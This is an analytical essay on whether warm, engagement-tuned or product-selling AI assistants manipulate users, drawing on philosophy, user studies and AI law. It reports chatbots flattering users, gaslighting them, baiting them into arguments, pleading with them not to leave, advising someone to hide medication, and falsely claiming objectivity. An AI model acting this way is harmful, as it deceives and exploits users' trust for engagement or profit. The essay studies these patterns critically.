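Klenk thinks manipulators are best identified by their lack of concern for showing people reasons. On his theory, they aim at some effect, and a wish to show reasons doesn't explain their choice of method. A fraudster who pretends to be someone's child in trouble may not particularly want to deceive, but he wants the money and will use whatever method gets it.

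Manipulation can be unintended. Klenk describes website owners who use software to test several designs and automatically adopt the most effective one, which may mislead customers. The owners only wanted sales, so a theory of manipulation that requires an intention to trick people will miss this case.

The usage-tuned assistant is very similar. Its developer chose its tone because it brought people back, and would have chosen a different one if that had worked better. For Klenk, this makes the assistant manipulative from the first night, even though its reply is identical to the straightforward assistant's. The selling assistant is manipulative too, because it recommends the remedy to get the payment.

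Words alone often don't reveal manipulation, so one of two identical replies can be manipulative while the other isn't. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The developers' different aims will also eventually lead to different replies. When the best advice is to stop chatting and go to bed, the straightforward assistant will probably give it, and the usage-tuned one may not.

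Klenk suggests looking for such differences by comparing a system's reply with the one it would have given if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. This comparison would show no difference on the woman's first night. Testers would need to run it on many conversations, especially those where good advice would make people use the product less.

The main weakness of Klenk's theory is that it may cover too much. He admits that all generative AI could turn out to be manipulative, because a language model can produce plausible text without any concern for truth. Comfort is also an awkward case, because someone who hugs a crying friend isn't trying to show them reasons for anything. Klenk could answer that the hug does reveal a reason to feel better, which is that somebody cares. That answer is harder to give for an AI, since people dispute whether it can care.

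### If the assistant admits that it is selling

Suppose the selling assistant adds, "The company that makes this pays us when you buy it." The three theories now lead to different conclusions. The payment is no longer hidden, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have much less reason to call the recommendation manipulative. On Noggle's theory, the answer depends on whether the disclosure corrects the woman's mistake. After a month of kindness, she may read it and still feel sure that the assistant wouldn't recommend anything bad for her. For Klenk, the recommendation is still manipulative if the developer has the assistant suggest whatever makes the developer money.

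Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". Robert Arrington replied that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power.

Their replies are less reassuring about an assistant that sells. Unlike a billboard, an assistant is something people ask for advice, and it can sell to them in the same friendly voice it used to help them last week. It can also persuade people to part with money. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, one typed conversation with an AI persuaded people to give to charity, but the gifts were small and came from money the researchers had provided, so the result may not carry over to sales.

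### No manner is neutral

All three theories face the objection that every way of speaking to people influences them. Patients are more likely to agree to an operation if their surgeon says that 90 percent survive than if the surgeon says that 10 percent die, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one first. A teacher who hands back a weak essay has to begin with either its merits or its faults. An AI's reply must also have some tone, so perhaps it is unfair to call a kind tone manipulative.

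Experiments support the first part of this objection. A developer who removes an AI's warmth still influences people, but in a different way. In the flood-barrier study, the assistant that was neither warm nor tailored to the listener reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were more likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version of the AI than to any other version.

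But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. He can't defend himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

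This is a good answer to a company that exploits its users, but it doesn't help a well-meaning developer choose a tone. The developer can consider the tone's purpose, its effect on accuracy, and whose interests it serves. A surgeon might mention the survival rate first so that a terrified patient can think clearly, or because the hospital earns more from operations. The patient might come away with a correct or false idea of the risk. Surgeons and teachers also have professional duties to the people they influence, while the developer of the assistant tuned for usage earns money when people come back, whether or not the assistant helps them.

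Purpose is the hardest of these to check from outside, because companies usually have several reasons for choosing a tone. It helps to ask whether the developer would keep the tone if it made people use the product less. A developer who chose it to help people take in advice would still have a reason to keep it, while one who chose it to increase usage would not.

### Manipulating people for their own good

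Influence may be manipulative even when its purpose is good, the information is accurate and the person benefits. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a well-meaning doctor who wants a patient to take a medicine the patient needs. The doctor makes it clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and the intimidated patient agrees in order to stay on good terms. Faden and her colleagues consider this manipulation because the patient gave in to pressure without being convinced.

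A warm AI could have a similar effect on someone who doesn't want to disappoint it. Suppose the woman agrees to see a doctor only because the assistant told her how worried it is about her. The visit may do her good, but she has not decided for herself that she needs it. If the assistant explained why several weeks of bad sleep are worth a visit, she could go for that reason instead.

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing, though another way would have been better. On this view, other considerations can outweigh the presumption against manipulation.

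Some philosophers go further. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. He thinks people need this "social lubricant" to get along, so manipulation isn't typically bad. If we use the word as Cohen does, the straightforward assistant may be manipulating the woman without doing anything wrong.

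The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Anne Barnhill suggests it is often more useful to find which feature of an influence makes people suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem. For the usage-tuned assistant, that feature is the developer's reason for choosing the tone, and for the selling assistant, it is the undisclosed payment.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

A developer may also make an assistant manipulative by accident. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter users, which OpenAI said it had not planned.

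If manipulation requires an intention to hide something or to trick someone, the flattery was not manipulation, however much it influenced people. Some philosophers accept this kind of conclusion but say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or can have "manipulation-like" effects. Others drop the requirement of intention. Klenk's theory does not require intention either, because he allows us to look at what a method of influence is for. If training has shaped a reply to win approval, that is the reply's function, even if nobody wrote it down.

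Another option is to look at how careful the developer was. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone if they intend to get the other person to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. They needn't be aware of this intention. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks this can be manipulative even if Joan never consciously meant it.

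Carelessness seems the most useful standard for companies, because outsiders can investigate what a developer rewarded, what it tested and what it did with the results. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled its testers, which is evidence of carelessness but not of a plan to exploit anybody. The company began to withdraw the update within days. If it had kept the flattering model because users liked it, the flattery would have become deliberate.

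### Patterns in real conversations

Researchers have found behaviour in real chatbots that resembles that of the usage-tuned and selling assistants. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues for an April 2026 workshop, describes designs that exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships. A design counts as one of these patterns only if it leads users to act in the product's interests rather than their own.

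The researchers identified seven patterns from three studies. In the first, they interviewed people who said they were in a romantic relationship with an AI and collected excerpts from their chats. In the second, they examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults and interviewed 12 of them. In the third, one researcher held exploratory conversations with characters on Character.ai.

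| Pattern | What the chatbot does | How a company could profit |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | Starts arguments, for example by accusing the user of not really loving it | The argument uses up the free messages |
| Isolating | Suggests that family or friends won't understand | The user pays for support they no longer seek elsewhere |
| Manufacturing intimacy | Treats ordinary remarks as brave confessions | Attached users subscribe, and their secrets help to target advertising |
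| Endless coaxing | Ends replies with another question or offer | Longer chats allow more advertisements or paid messages |
| Soliciting care | Begs the user not to abandon it | The user buys it virtual gifts |
| Excessive validation | Praises the user or presents a weakness as a strength | Users keep paying for the praise |
| Gaslighting | Makes users doubt their own ideas | Users rely on the chatbot for the right answer |

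One woman told her AI boyfriend that she gave up on things easily. He replied that giving up was a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see it as "a really smart thing to do". Another user noticed that Google's Gemini had been subtly complimenting her and asked about it. It answered, "I'm being totally objective; you're just genuinely good." In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also described an AI as objective when it took their side. Here Gemini made the claim itself, just when the user had begun to see through the flattery.

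These examples show that such conversations happen, but not how often, because some participants chose which excerpts to share and the researchers didn't count how many times each pattern occurred. The researchers also inferred most of the commercial motives from how companies could make money. The evidence is most direct for baiting, since users reported that chatbots drew them into arguments and then demanded payment or made them watch advertisements, but the researchers didn't show that anyone had designed the chatbots to do this. Hiniker and colleagues say that future patterns could emerge by accident, from training that rewards whatever makes money.

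The categories are also rather broad. In one conversation, someone told a Character.ai chatbot that they disliked how their psychiatric medication made them feel. The chatbot eventually gave them dangerous advice, suggesting that they hide the pills and lie about it. The researchers call this gaslighting because the chatbot cast doubt on the need for treatment. But the chatbot was also going along with what the user had said they wanted, which looks more like sycophancy.

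### Saying goodbye

The end of a conversation is a good place to look for manipulation, because the user has just said what they want. Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied emotional appeals by companion apps in *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (2025). Hiniker and colleagues cite the paper as showing that AI systems make manipulative appeals to users. In their own material, Hiniker and colleagues found companions that told users not to go or urged them to come back soon. When one user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew and said they might get into trouble, the chatbot replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt."

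A chatbot's plea to stay is open, so it is hard to count as hidden influence unless the user doesn't know why the chatbot makes it. Noggle's theory fits better, because the claim that a few minutes won't hurt may be false, and a user who stays despite knowing better is acting against their own judgement. The plea is also manipulative on Klenk's theory if the company has trained the chatbot to say whatever keeps people talking.

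A human friend might say the same thing at the end of an evening, but the friend gives up some of their own time and would really miss the other person. A chatbot that says "don't abandon me" asks for sympathy for a need it may not have. One user told the researchers that she felt bad when she made her companion replace such a message, as if she were ignoring what it had said.

General-purpose assistants tend to use a milder method. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praised a request, answered it and then offered to do more, such as suggesting other ways to cook potatoes. Such offers are often useful and easy to ignore, but they become suspicious if the assistant makes them even when there is nothing left to say. A developer could test for this by checking whether the offers become rarer once people have what they came for.

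### Tests for developers

Anthropic has published a disclosure test for its model Claude. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. The test is close to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, and it works well for the selling assistant, which would have to reveal the payment.

The test works less well for the usage-tuned assistant, because a model may not know why its developer chose its tone. It could disclose everything it knows and still pass. The developer would have to take the test too, for example by asking whether it would be comfortable telling the woman, "We chose this tone because it makes people come back more often."

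OpenAI has put more emphasis on what users want. After the flattery of 2025, it promised to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction, and a later version of its Model Spec says models should adapt their tone to each person's preferences. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide than a thumbs-up after one reply, but it can't rule out manipulation. The woman might be satisfied for years with a remedy she bought because of a false belief. People may also prefer the tone that keeps them up late.

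Hiniker and colleagues would restrict the training itself. They say developers should never optimise a chatbot for engagement or attachment, and should encourage attachment only when it serves one of the user's specific goals, as it might in a therapy chatbot. This would rule out the usage-tuned assistant, regardless of what it says to the woman. But a developer could follow the rule and still reward engagement indirectly, because users may give higher ratings to replies that make them want to stay. Hiniker and colleagues also propose regular tests for manipulative behaviour, based on research into human relationships. These tests could catch a chatbot that pleads with people not to leave, even if its developer never meant to reward that.

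## Can people consent to this influence, and what does the law require?

People often agree to be influenced, for instance when they hire a personal trainer or buy a ticket for a sad film. But someone who starts using a general-purpose assistant usually agrees only to its terms of service, which is very weak evidence that they accept how its tone may affect them. A company accused of manipulating its users would therefore have little support for replying that they agreed to it.

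### What valid consent needs

The usual account of consent comes from medicine and research. The Belmont Report, written by a US government commission in 1979, says that research participants must receive information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Research rules also let them withdraw at any time. The woman who has slept badly since her divorce can serve as a test of this account. Suppose she has just asked a warm assistant for help and has never changed its settings.

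To give informed consent, a user would need to know that the developer chose the assistant's tone, why it did so and how the tone might affect her. The developer can explain its reasons but may not know the effects. A surgeon can quote an operation's complication rate, but nobody can yet tell a user how likely she is to become dependent on a kind assistant. She could still consent, just as patients can agree to try a new treatment if their doctors admit what they don't know. A developer could be equally open, but people usually get a default tone without any such conversation.

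She would also have to understand how the information applies to her. Accepting that AI can flatter people is much easier than noticing it in one's own conversation, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed.

A user can refuse this influence by closing the app or, in ChatGPT, turning the warmth down. But her silence counts as agreement under a default setting, and she can't refuse a tone if she doesn't realise that somebody chose it. She would have even less freedom if her employer or health service offered only one assistant.

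She can withdraw her consent to the tone in seconds by switching to a plainer one, but its effects may be harder to undo. If months of reassurance have changed what feels right to her, no setting will restore her earlier judgement. Many operations can't be undone either, but surgeons get the patient's consent before they operate.

A warm default tone doesn't meet these conditions for consent, but neither does a nurse's friendly greeting, and it would be unreasonable to require a signed form for that. People expect ordinary kindness, such as a sentence of sympathy, and know roughly what it does to them, so it hardly needs consent. Consent matters more when influence goes beyond what people expect. It is needed when a developer has tuned an AI's tone to bring people back, or when a simulated friendship deepens over weeks.

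In *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Evan Selinger considers the objection that people will learn to enjoy humanlike AI safely, as they did with films, which also stir feelings with things that aren't real. He replies that someone who buys a ticket for a horror film knows the monster can't attack them, and that the film is the same for everyone and ends. A chatbot adapts to what each person tells it, may serve commercial motives they can't see, and never has to stop. Selinger concludes that it is much harder to consent meaningfully to a humanlike chatbot. His argument is strongest for companions. It is weaker when someone asks an assistant to convert ounces to grams, because that exchange, like a film, has a clear purpose and end.

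### Children

Children are the clearest case of people who can't give valid consent, because some don't understand what they are dealing with. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle is concerned that AI affects how children learn to tell people from objects. Researchers have interviewed parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the computer or phone. Such interviews can't show how common this belief is, but an "AI system" label may mean nothing to a child who holds it.

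In medicine, parents consent on behalf of young children, and doctors also seek the child's agreement as the child gets older. Parents could do something similar with an AI. But a parent who approves a homework helper in September may not know that by December the child is telling it about trouble with friends. A parent's permission is therefore a poor substitute for limits on how the AI behaves, such as a rule that it never claims to love a child.

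### People in distress

The man with the tight chest knows he is talking to software, but he is frightened, and a frightened person may accept whatever makes the fear stop. Asking him at midnight whether he consents to a soothing tone would be useless and would delay the advice he needs.

One way to get consent is to ask people while they are calm. Some patients with recurring mental illness write down how they want others to treat them in a crisis, and a user could similarly tell an assistant to be gentle when they are upset but always to mention serious possibilities. Most people will never do this, so the developer has to choose the assistant's manner without their consent, much as an ambulance crew treats a patient who can't discuss treatment. The crew may do this only in the patient's interest, and the same rule would bar the developer from using the man's fear to keep him chatting.

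### People who are already attached

Attachment makes it harder to refuse or withdraw consent. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) identified emotional attachment in 4,432 posts about Character.AI, roughly a fifth of the posts it examined. One user described sobbing after losing access to a favourite chatbot that had helped them cope with loneliness. Someone this attached can still leave, but leaving would be more painful for them than for a new user.

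Some users also feel they owe the chatbot something. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum, in which some users treated the chatbot as if it had needs and occasionally put those needs before their own. If the chatbot has no feelings, someone who stays because they believe leaving would hurt it isn't choosing freely.

Attached users may well say they are happy to continue, but the relationship has helped to shape that answer, so a company can't settle the question of consent just by asking them. Their answer still has some value, since human relationships also shape what people want. It would count for more if they had agreed to something similar before they became attached, or if they still agreed after a few weeks away. Suddenly withdrawing the warmth for their own good would be no better, since they haven't consented to that either,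 and the Replika update showed how painful it can be.

### What therapists owe in return

Psychotherapy shows that people can consent to a warm relationship that is meant to change them. A patient may come to trust the therapist deeply, and the therapist uses that trust to help the patient see things differently. The patient can't know in advance exactly what will change, so therapy would be impossible if consent required complete information. Therapists therefore keep discussing consent as the work goes on.

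Therapy patients make themselves vulnerable, and several rules protect them. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain the nature and expected course of therapy, the fees and the limits of confidentiality as early as feasible. It bars them from exploiting patients or having sex with them. They must also end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, isn't likely to benefit or is being harmed by it. If a psychologist breaks these rules, the patient can complain to a body that can revoke the psychologist's licence.

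The duty to end therapy is the most useful comparison. Like AI companies, therapists who charge by the session earn more when people return, but their profession responded with a duty that works against that interest. If the woman's sleep improved, a good therapist would end the sessions. A developer that judges its assistant by how often people return has a reason to want her to continue.

Therapists and their patients also agree on a goal, so both can tell whether the relationship is working. An ordinary assistant has no such agreement with its users. The woman asked about sleep, and if the conversations become nightly company, neither she nor the developer ever chose that purpose. An assistant could copy part of the therapist's practice by asking her every few weeks whether the conversations are helping with her sleep.

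A relationship-seeking AI also differs from a therapist in how it shows warmth. Many therapists say little about themselves, and what they do share is normally for the patient's benefit. The AI may describe experiences it never had. Therapists can be very warm without inventing anything, so an assistant could be too.

One reasonable objection to comparing assistants with therapists is that most people who chat with an assistant aren't in treatment. If every kind reply created a therapist's duties, companies might make their assistants cold or have them refuse to discuss feelings at all. The duties could instead grow with the relationship. A company whose product remembers someone's secrets and talks to them every night would owe them much more than one whose product helped them once with a recipe.

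### Does it help to know that it's an AI?

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the simpler protection of making sure people know they are dealing with an AI. But labelling an adviser as an AI did not weaken the effect of its flattery, and experiments on political persuasion have had similar results.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could have been chance, and the AI label made almost no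 difference compared with no label.

Other studies have found that AI labels affect people's judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people's opinion of an argument is not a reliable measure of how much it influences them. In another study in the survey, people thought less of an adviser once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

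In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations and compared them with a more informative notice. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers had instructed it to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both labelling the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

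| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although nearly 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it. It gave them almost no new information, since 98 or 99 percent of the group without a label also knew they had been talking to an AI. About 30 percent of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label. The label also didn't make the chatbot seem colder or more manipulative.

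The instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half. People who had read them argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They didn't become noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, so ending the chat early doesn't explain their resistance.

This is good evidence that telling people about an AI's purpose can protect them better than telling them it's an AI. It's less clear whether the notice improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious. The chatbot argued with facts, some of which may have deserved to change people's minds, and the experiment didn't test whether people rejected the weak arguments more than the strong ones.

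It is also unclear why this notice worked when warnings about flattery and biased autocomplete did not. It may have worked because it was specific. People knew which conclusion the chatbot was meant to lead them to, so they knew what to discount, and learning that it had been ordered to hide this aim gave them a reason to resist. A warning that a chatbot may agree too readily leaves people to work out when this is happening, and many would rather believe that they are in the right.

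A similar notice for a warm assistant would explain why the developer chose that tone. The experiment didn't test such a notice. Its value would also depend on the company's honesty, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may get used to such notices. This may be a greater problem for a warm assistant, because its tone is present in every conversation, while a political campaign ends.

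### Reminders that could hurt

Some laws go further and require chatbots to keep reminding people that they aren't talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, think these reminders could backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

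They point out that people who become attached to chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. Reminding them that the chatbot isn't human could therefore strengthen the attachment the reminder is meant to prevent. It could also hurt lonely people to be reminded that the only thing that makes them feel supported isn't a person. The two researchers fear that, in the worst case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join one.

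Some of these claims are better supported than others. In the closeness experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, people could feel close to a partner they knew was an AI, but they wrote it shorter answers, which counts against the idea that the reminder makes people open up. The concern about suicide has very little evidence behind it, and one message can't show that a reminder would have made things worse. The paper reports no new experiment and calls for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

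Disclaimers can also make people like a chatbot less. *CompanionSim* (2026) collected people's ratings of chatbots and found that people tended to like a chatbot less, and to trust its competence less, when it said it was an AI. This differs from the result for the banner in the political experiment, perhaps because a disclaimer in the middle of a conversation is harder to ignore. A regulator might want lower trust when someone asks for medical advice, but a lonely person could lose some comfort without gaining any human company.

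A sensible reminder might therefore do more than repeat a fact the person already knows. If someone has talked to a chatbot about their loneliness for two hours, the reminder could suggest ringing a friend they mentioned earlier. This would give the person something to do, but whether it works better needs to be tested.

### A plainer default

Developers could also reduce the need for consent by changing the product. The most direct way is to make the system's default manner plain and let people choose a warmer one, so that only people who asked for warmth would be exposed to it.

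The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that most people would lose little, since participants got used to the reserved versions of the AI and their emotional health was no worse. People in an unusual situation might lose more. Someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis may need a gentle reply more than anyone, but is unlikely to look through the settings menu to get one.

A chatbot can be plain by default and still be friendly. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, proposes removing features that suggest a personality or inner life, such as a well-timed "hmm" or a claim to enjoy the conversation. A companion app could support someone without telling them "I also feel that way sometimes". Selinger would likewise keep only the human qualities an AI needs to do its job, and have developers justify any others. He notes that ChatGPT once told him it couldn't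 form friendships, but one of its later voices answered "Of course we are!" when he asked whether they were friends.

Some evidence suggests that people wouldn't miss these features. In *CompanionSim*'s ratings, a chatbot's claims about its relationship with the user were consistently associated with lower likability and trust. However, removing these features may not reduce reliance on bad advice. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent were more likely to accept its advice, while those who thought it had feelings were slightly less likely to. The study didn't show cause and effect, but it suggests that people could still trust an assistant too much because it sounds knowledgeable, even if it doesn't appear to have feelings.

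Small changes in wording don't always matter. In another experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, a system that called itself "I" didn't seem more human overall than one that called itself "the system". Developers would do better to start by limiting claims of friendship, love or personal experience than by banning pronouns, because such claims can mislead people about what they are dealing with.

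### Letting people adjust the personality

Another option is to let people set the AI's manner themselves. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave people eight sliders for a chatbot's personality and found that their preferences depended on the task. Some people changed the settings steadily, and others changed them in reaction to particular replies. But across all three tasks, people wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and decent. The differences between tasks are an argument against any single default, warm or plain, since the same person may want different things from a talk about a nightmare and a talk about leading a team.

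According to Freire and colleagues, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes regularly asking users to adjust a chatbot's personality traits, as players do with characters in a role-playing game, to help them remember that somebody constructed the personality. He also suggests giving users a short introduction before they start and having the chatbot occasionally step out of character.

The slider study gives some reason to doubt the first of these ideas. People who had moved the sliders still came to see the chatbot as more human, so knowing that its personality was adjustable did not obviously prevent that impression. Players can also become fond of a game character whose face they designed. But the study had no comparison group without sliders, so Birch's proposal still needs a proper test.

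Adjustable personalities improve consent in one respect, because people who set an AI's warmth know that it is a setting. They may still not know how it affects the AI's answers. If the developer's own tests show that the AI makes more mistakes or agrees with people more often on the warmer setting, adding this to the label on a "warmer" slider would make it more informative.

### The case for warmth as the default

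The best argument for a warm default is that many people who benefit from kindness will never ask for it. People often leave settings as they find them. If the woman gets a blunt list of reasons for insomnia, she may close the app before she reaches the advice to see a doctor. A few kind words might keep her reading, and they do little harm if the advice remains accurate.

Warmth can also help people say what is troubling them. Someone who is ashamed of a symptom or a debt may start with a vague question, and a cold answer may end the conversation. Freire and colleagues, who are mostly concerned with the risks, accept that humanlike features can make AI easier and more comfortable to use. They cite researchers who recommend combining a friendly tone and a simple avatar with clear information about what the system is.

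Kindness is also part of how people normally treat each other, and users haven't consented to coldness any more than to warmth.

These arguments support acknowledging people's feelings and giving bad news gently by default, but not claiming to have missed the user, treating agreement as kindness or trying to prolong every conversation. The woman can benefit from a gentle reply without believing that anyone is waiting for her to come back. A developer who adopts this default should also test its accuracy against a plainer version, because the Oxford researchers found that sympathy and errors can occur together.

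### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on these questions. Among other things, Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

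An ordinary warm assistant will rarely meet all these conditions. If the man with the tight chest stays at home and has a heart attack, the harm is significant, and the reassurance may have changed his decision. But a kind tone and an honest medical mistake are probably not a purposefully manipulative technique. If a developer tunes an assistant to increase usage, its tone is closer to such a technique, because the developer chose it for its effect on behaviour. The usual result, though, is that people chat for longer than they meant to, which is hard to call significant harm. A companion that pressed a suicidal user not to leave, because its developer had rewarded such pleas, would be much more likely to meet the conditions.

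Article 5 also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but again only where it materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban clearly covers children, but it isn't clear whether it covers an adult who is merely lonely or heartbroken.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. The Act's introduction also says the ban shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as those on explicit consent. So EU law, too, treats therapy as a special case because of its consent and professional standards.

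The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, added prohibited practices and delayed some other duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, says the new prohibition concerns AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amendments didn't make Article 5 a general rule about emotional influence.

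### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to far more assistants. Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know they are interacting with an AI by the start of the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone it, as the law firm COBALT points out. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it starts on 2 December for systems that were on the market before August, according to the European Commission (2026).

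An ordinary warm assistant falls under Article 50 of the EU AI Act unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that it is AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a single prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to comply. Hiding a notice in the terms of service or calling the product an "assistant" is not enough.

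Under the guidelines, periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, where an AI deals with children, gives health advice, talks to people who may be distressed, or could lead them to form an emotional attachment. Companion apps fit that description, but an ordinary assistant can come to fit it within a single conversation, as happened when the man asked about his chest. The guidelines also call for companies to keep notices proportionate so that people don't start to overlook them. They don't resolve the concern that reminders might hurt lonely people. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

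The Commission says the disclosure duty is partly meant to help people adjust their trust and avoid relying on AI too much. The labelling experiments give little reason to expect that just telling people something is an AI will do this. Article 50 is more useful against impersonation, where people don't know they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require a company to explain why its assistant is warm or how that warmth affects people.

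The guidelines also place AI autocomplete outside this duty because it doesn't hold a two-way exchange with the user. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop people from mistaking software for a person. But it means a tool like the biased writing assistant needs no such notice, while a chatbot that tells people the time may need one.

Article 50 also requires organisations that use an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. A voice assistant that detects sadness in someone's speech could therefore be covered, but a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words would not be. As the European Commission points out, meeting any of these duties doesn't make a system lawful in other respects, so a clearly labelled chatbot can still break Article 5.

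### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules specifically for human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating, and that interact emotionally with the public.

The draft also addressed several problems that a duty to disclose does not. It barred providers from designing systems to replace people's social lives, control their psychology or cause dependence. It also prohibited emotional manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Providers had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

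A rule about design goals would apply to a developer who tunes an assistant's tone to make people dependent, even if each reply looked harmless. The rule would be hard to enforce, because few companies write down that they want dependent users. An inspector would have to look at what the company measured and rewarded.

The draft's definition would cover a chatbot that plays a romantic partner, but probably not a polite tool for tax questions. It might or might not cover a general assistant that comforts people and remembers their troubles, depending on how much emotional interaction the definition requires. Companies have to follow the final rules, so the draft's wording is only a guide to what the regulator was trying to prevent.

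### Consumer law and California's SB 243

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but its general consumer law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can apply to a persuasive chatbot. *The Luring Test*, which Atleson wrote as an FTC lawyer, describes how this might work. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it leads people to act against their own goals.

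Atleson is particularly concerned about companies that exploit the unearned trust people place in chatbots. He says people should know if an AI is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. An assistant that recommends a herbal remedy without disclosing a payment for doing so would plainly fail this test. A warm tone alone wouldn't, since a kind reply harms nobody if it sells nothing and doesn't lead to a harmful decision.

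California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law excludes some video game characters, simple voice-controlled devices, and bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

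The operator of a companion chatbot must tell people that it's an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for damages.

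California's SB 243 does not require regular reminders for adults who know they are talking to an AI. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, whatever the user's age. For lonely adults, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection therefore applies more to New York's rule than to California's, though California's reminders could still upset a lonely teenager.

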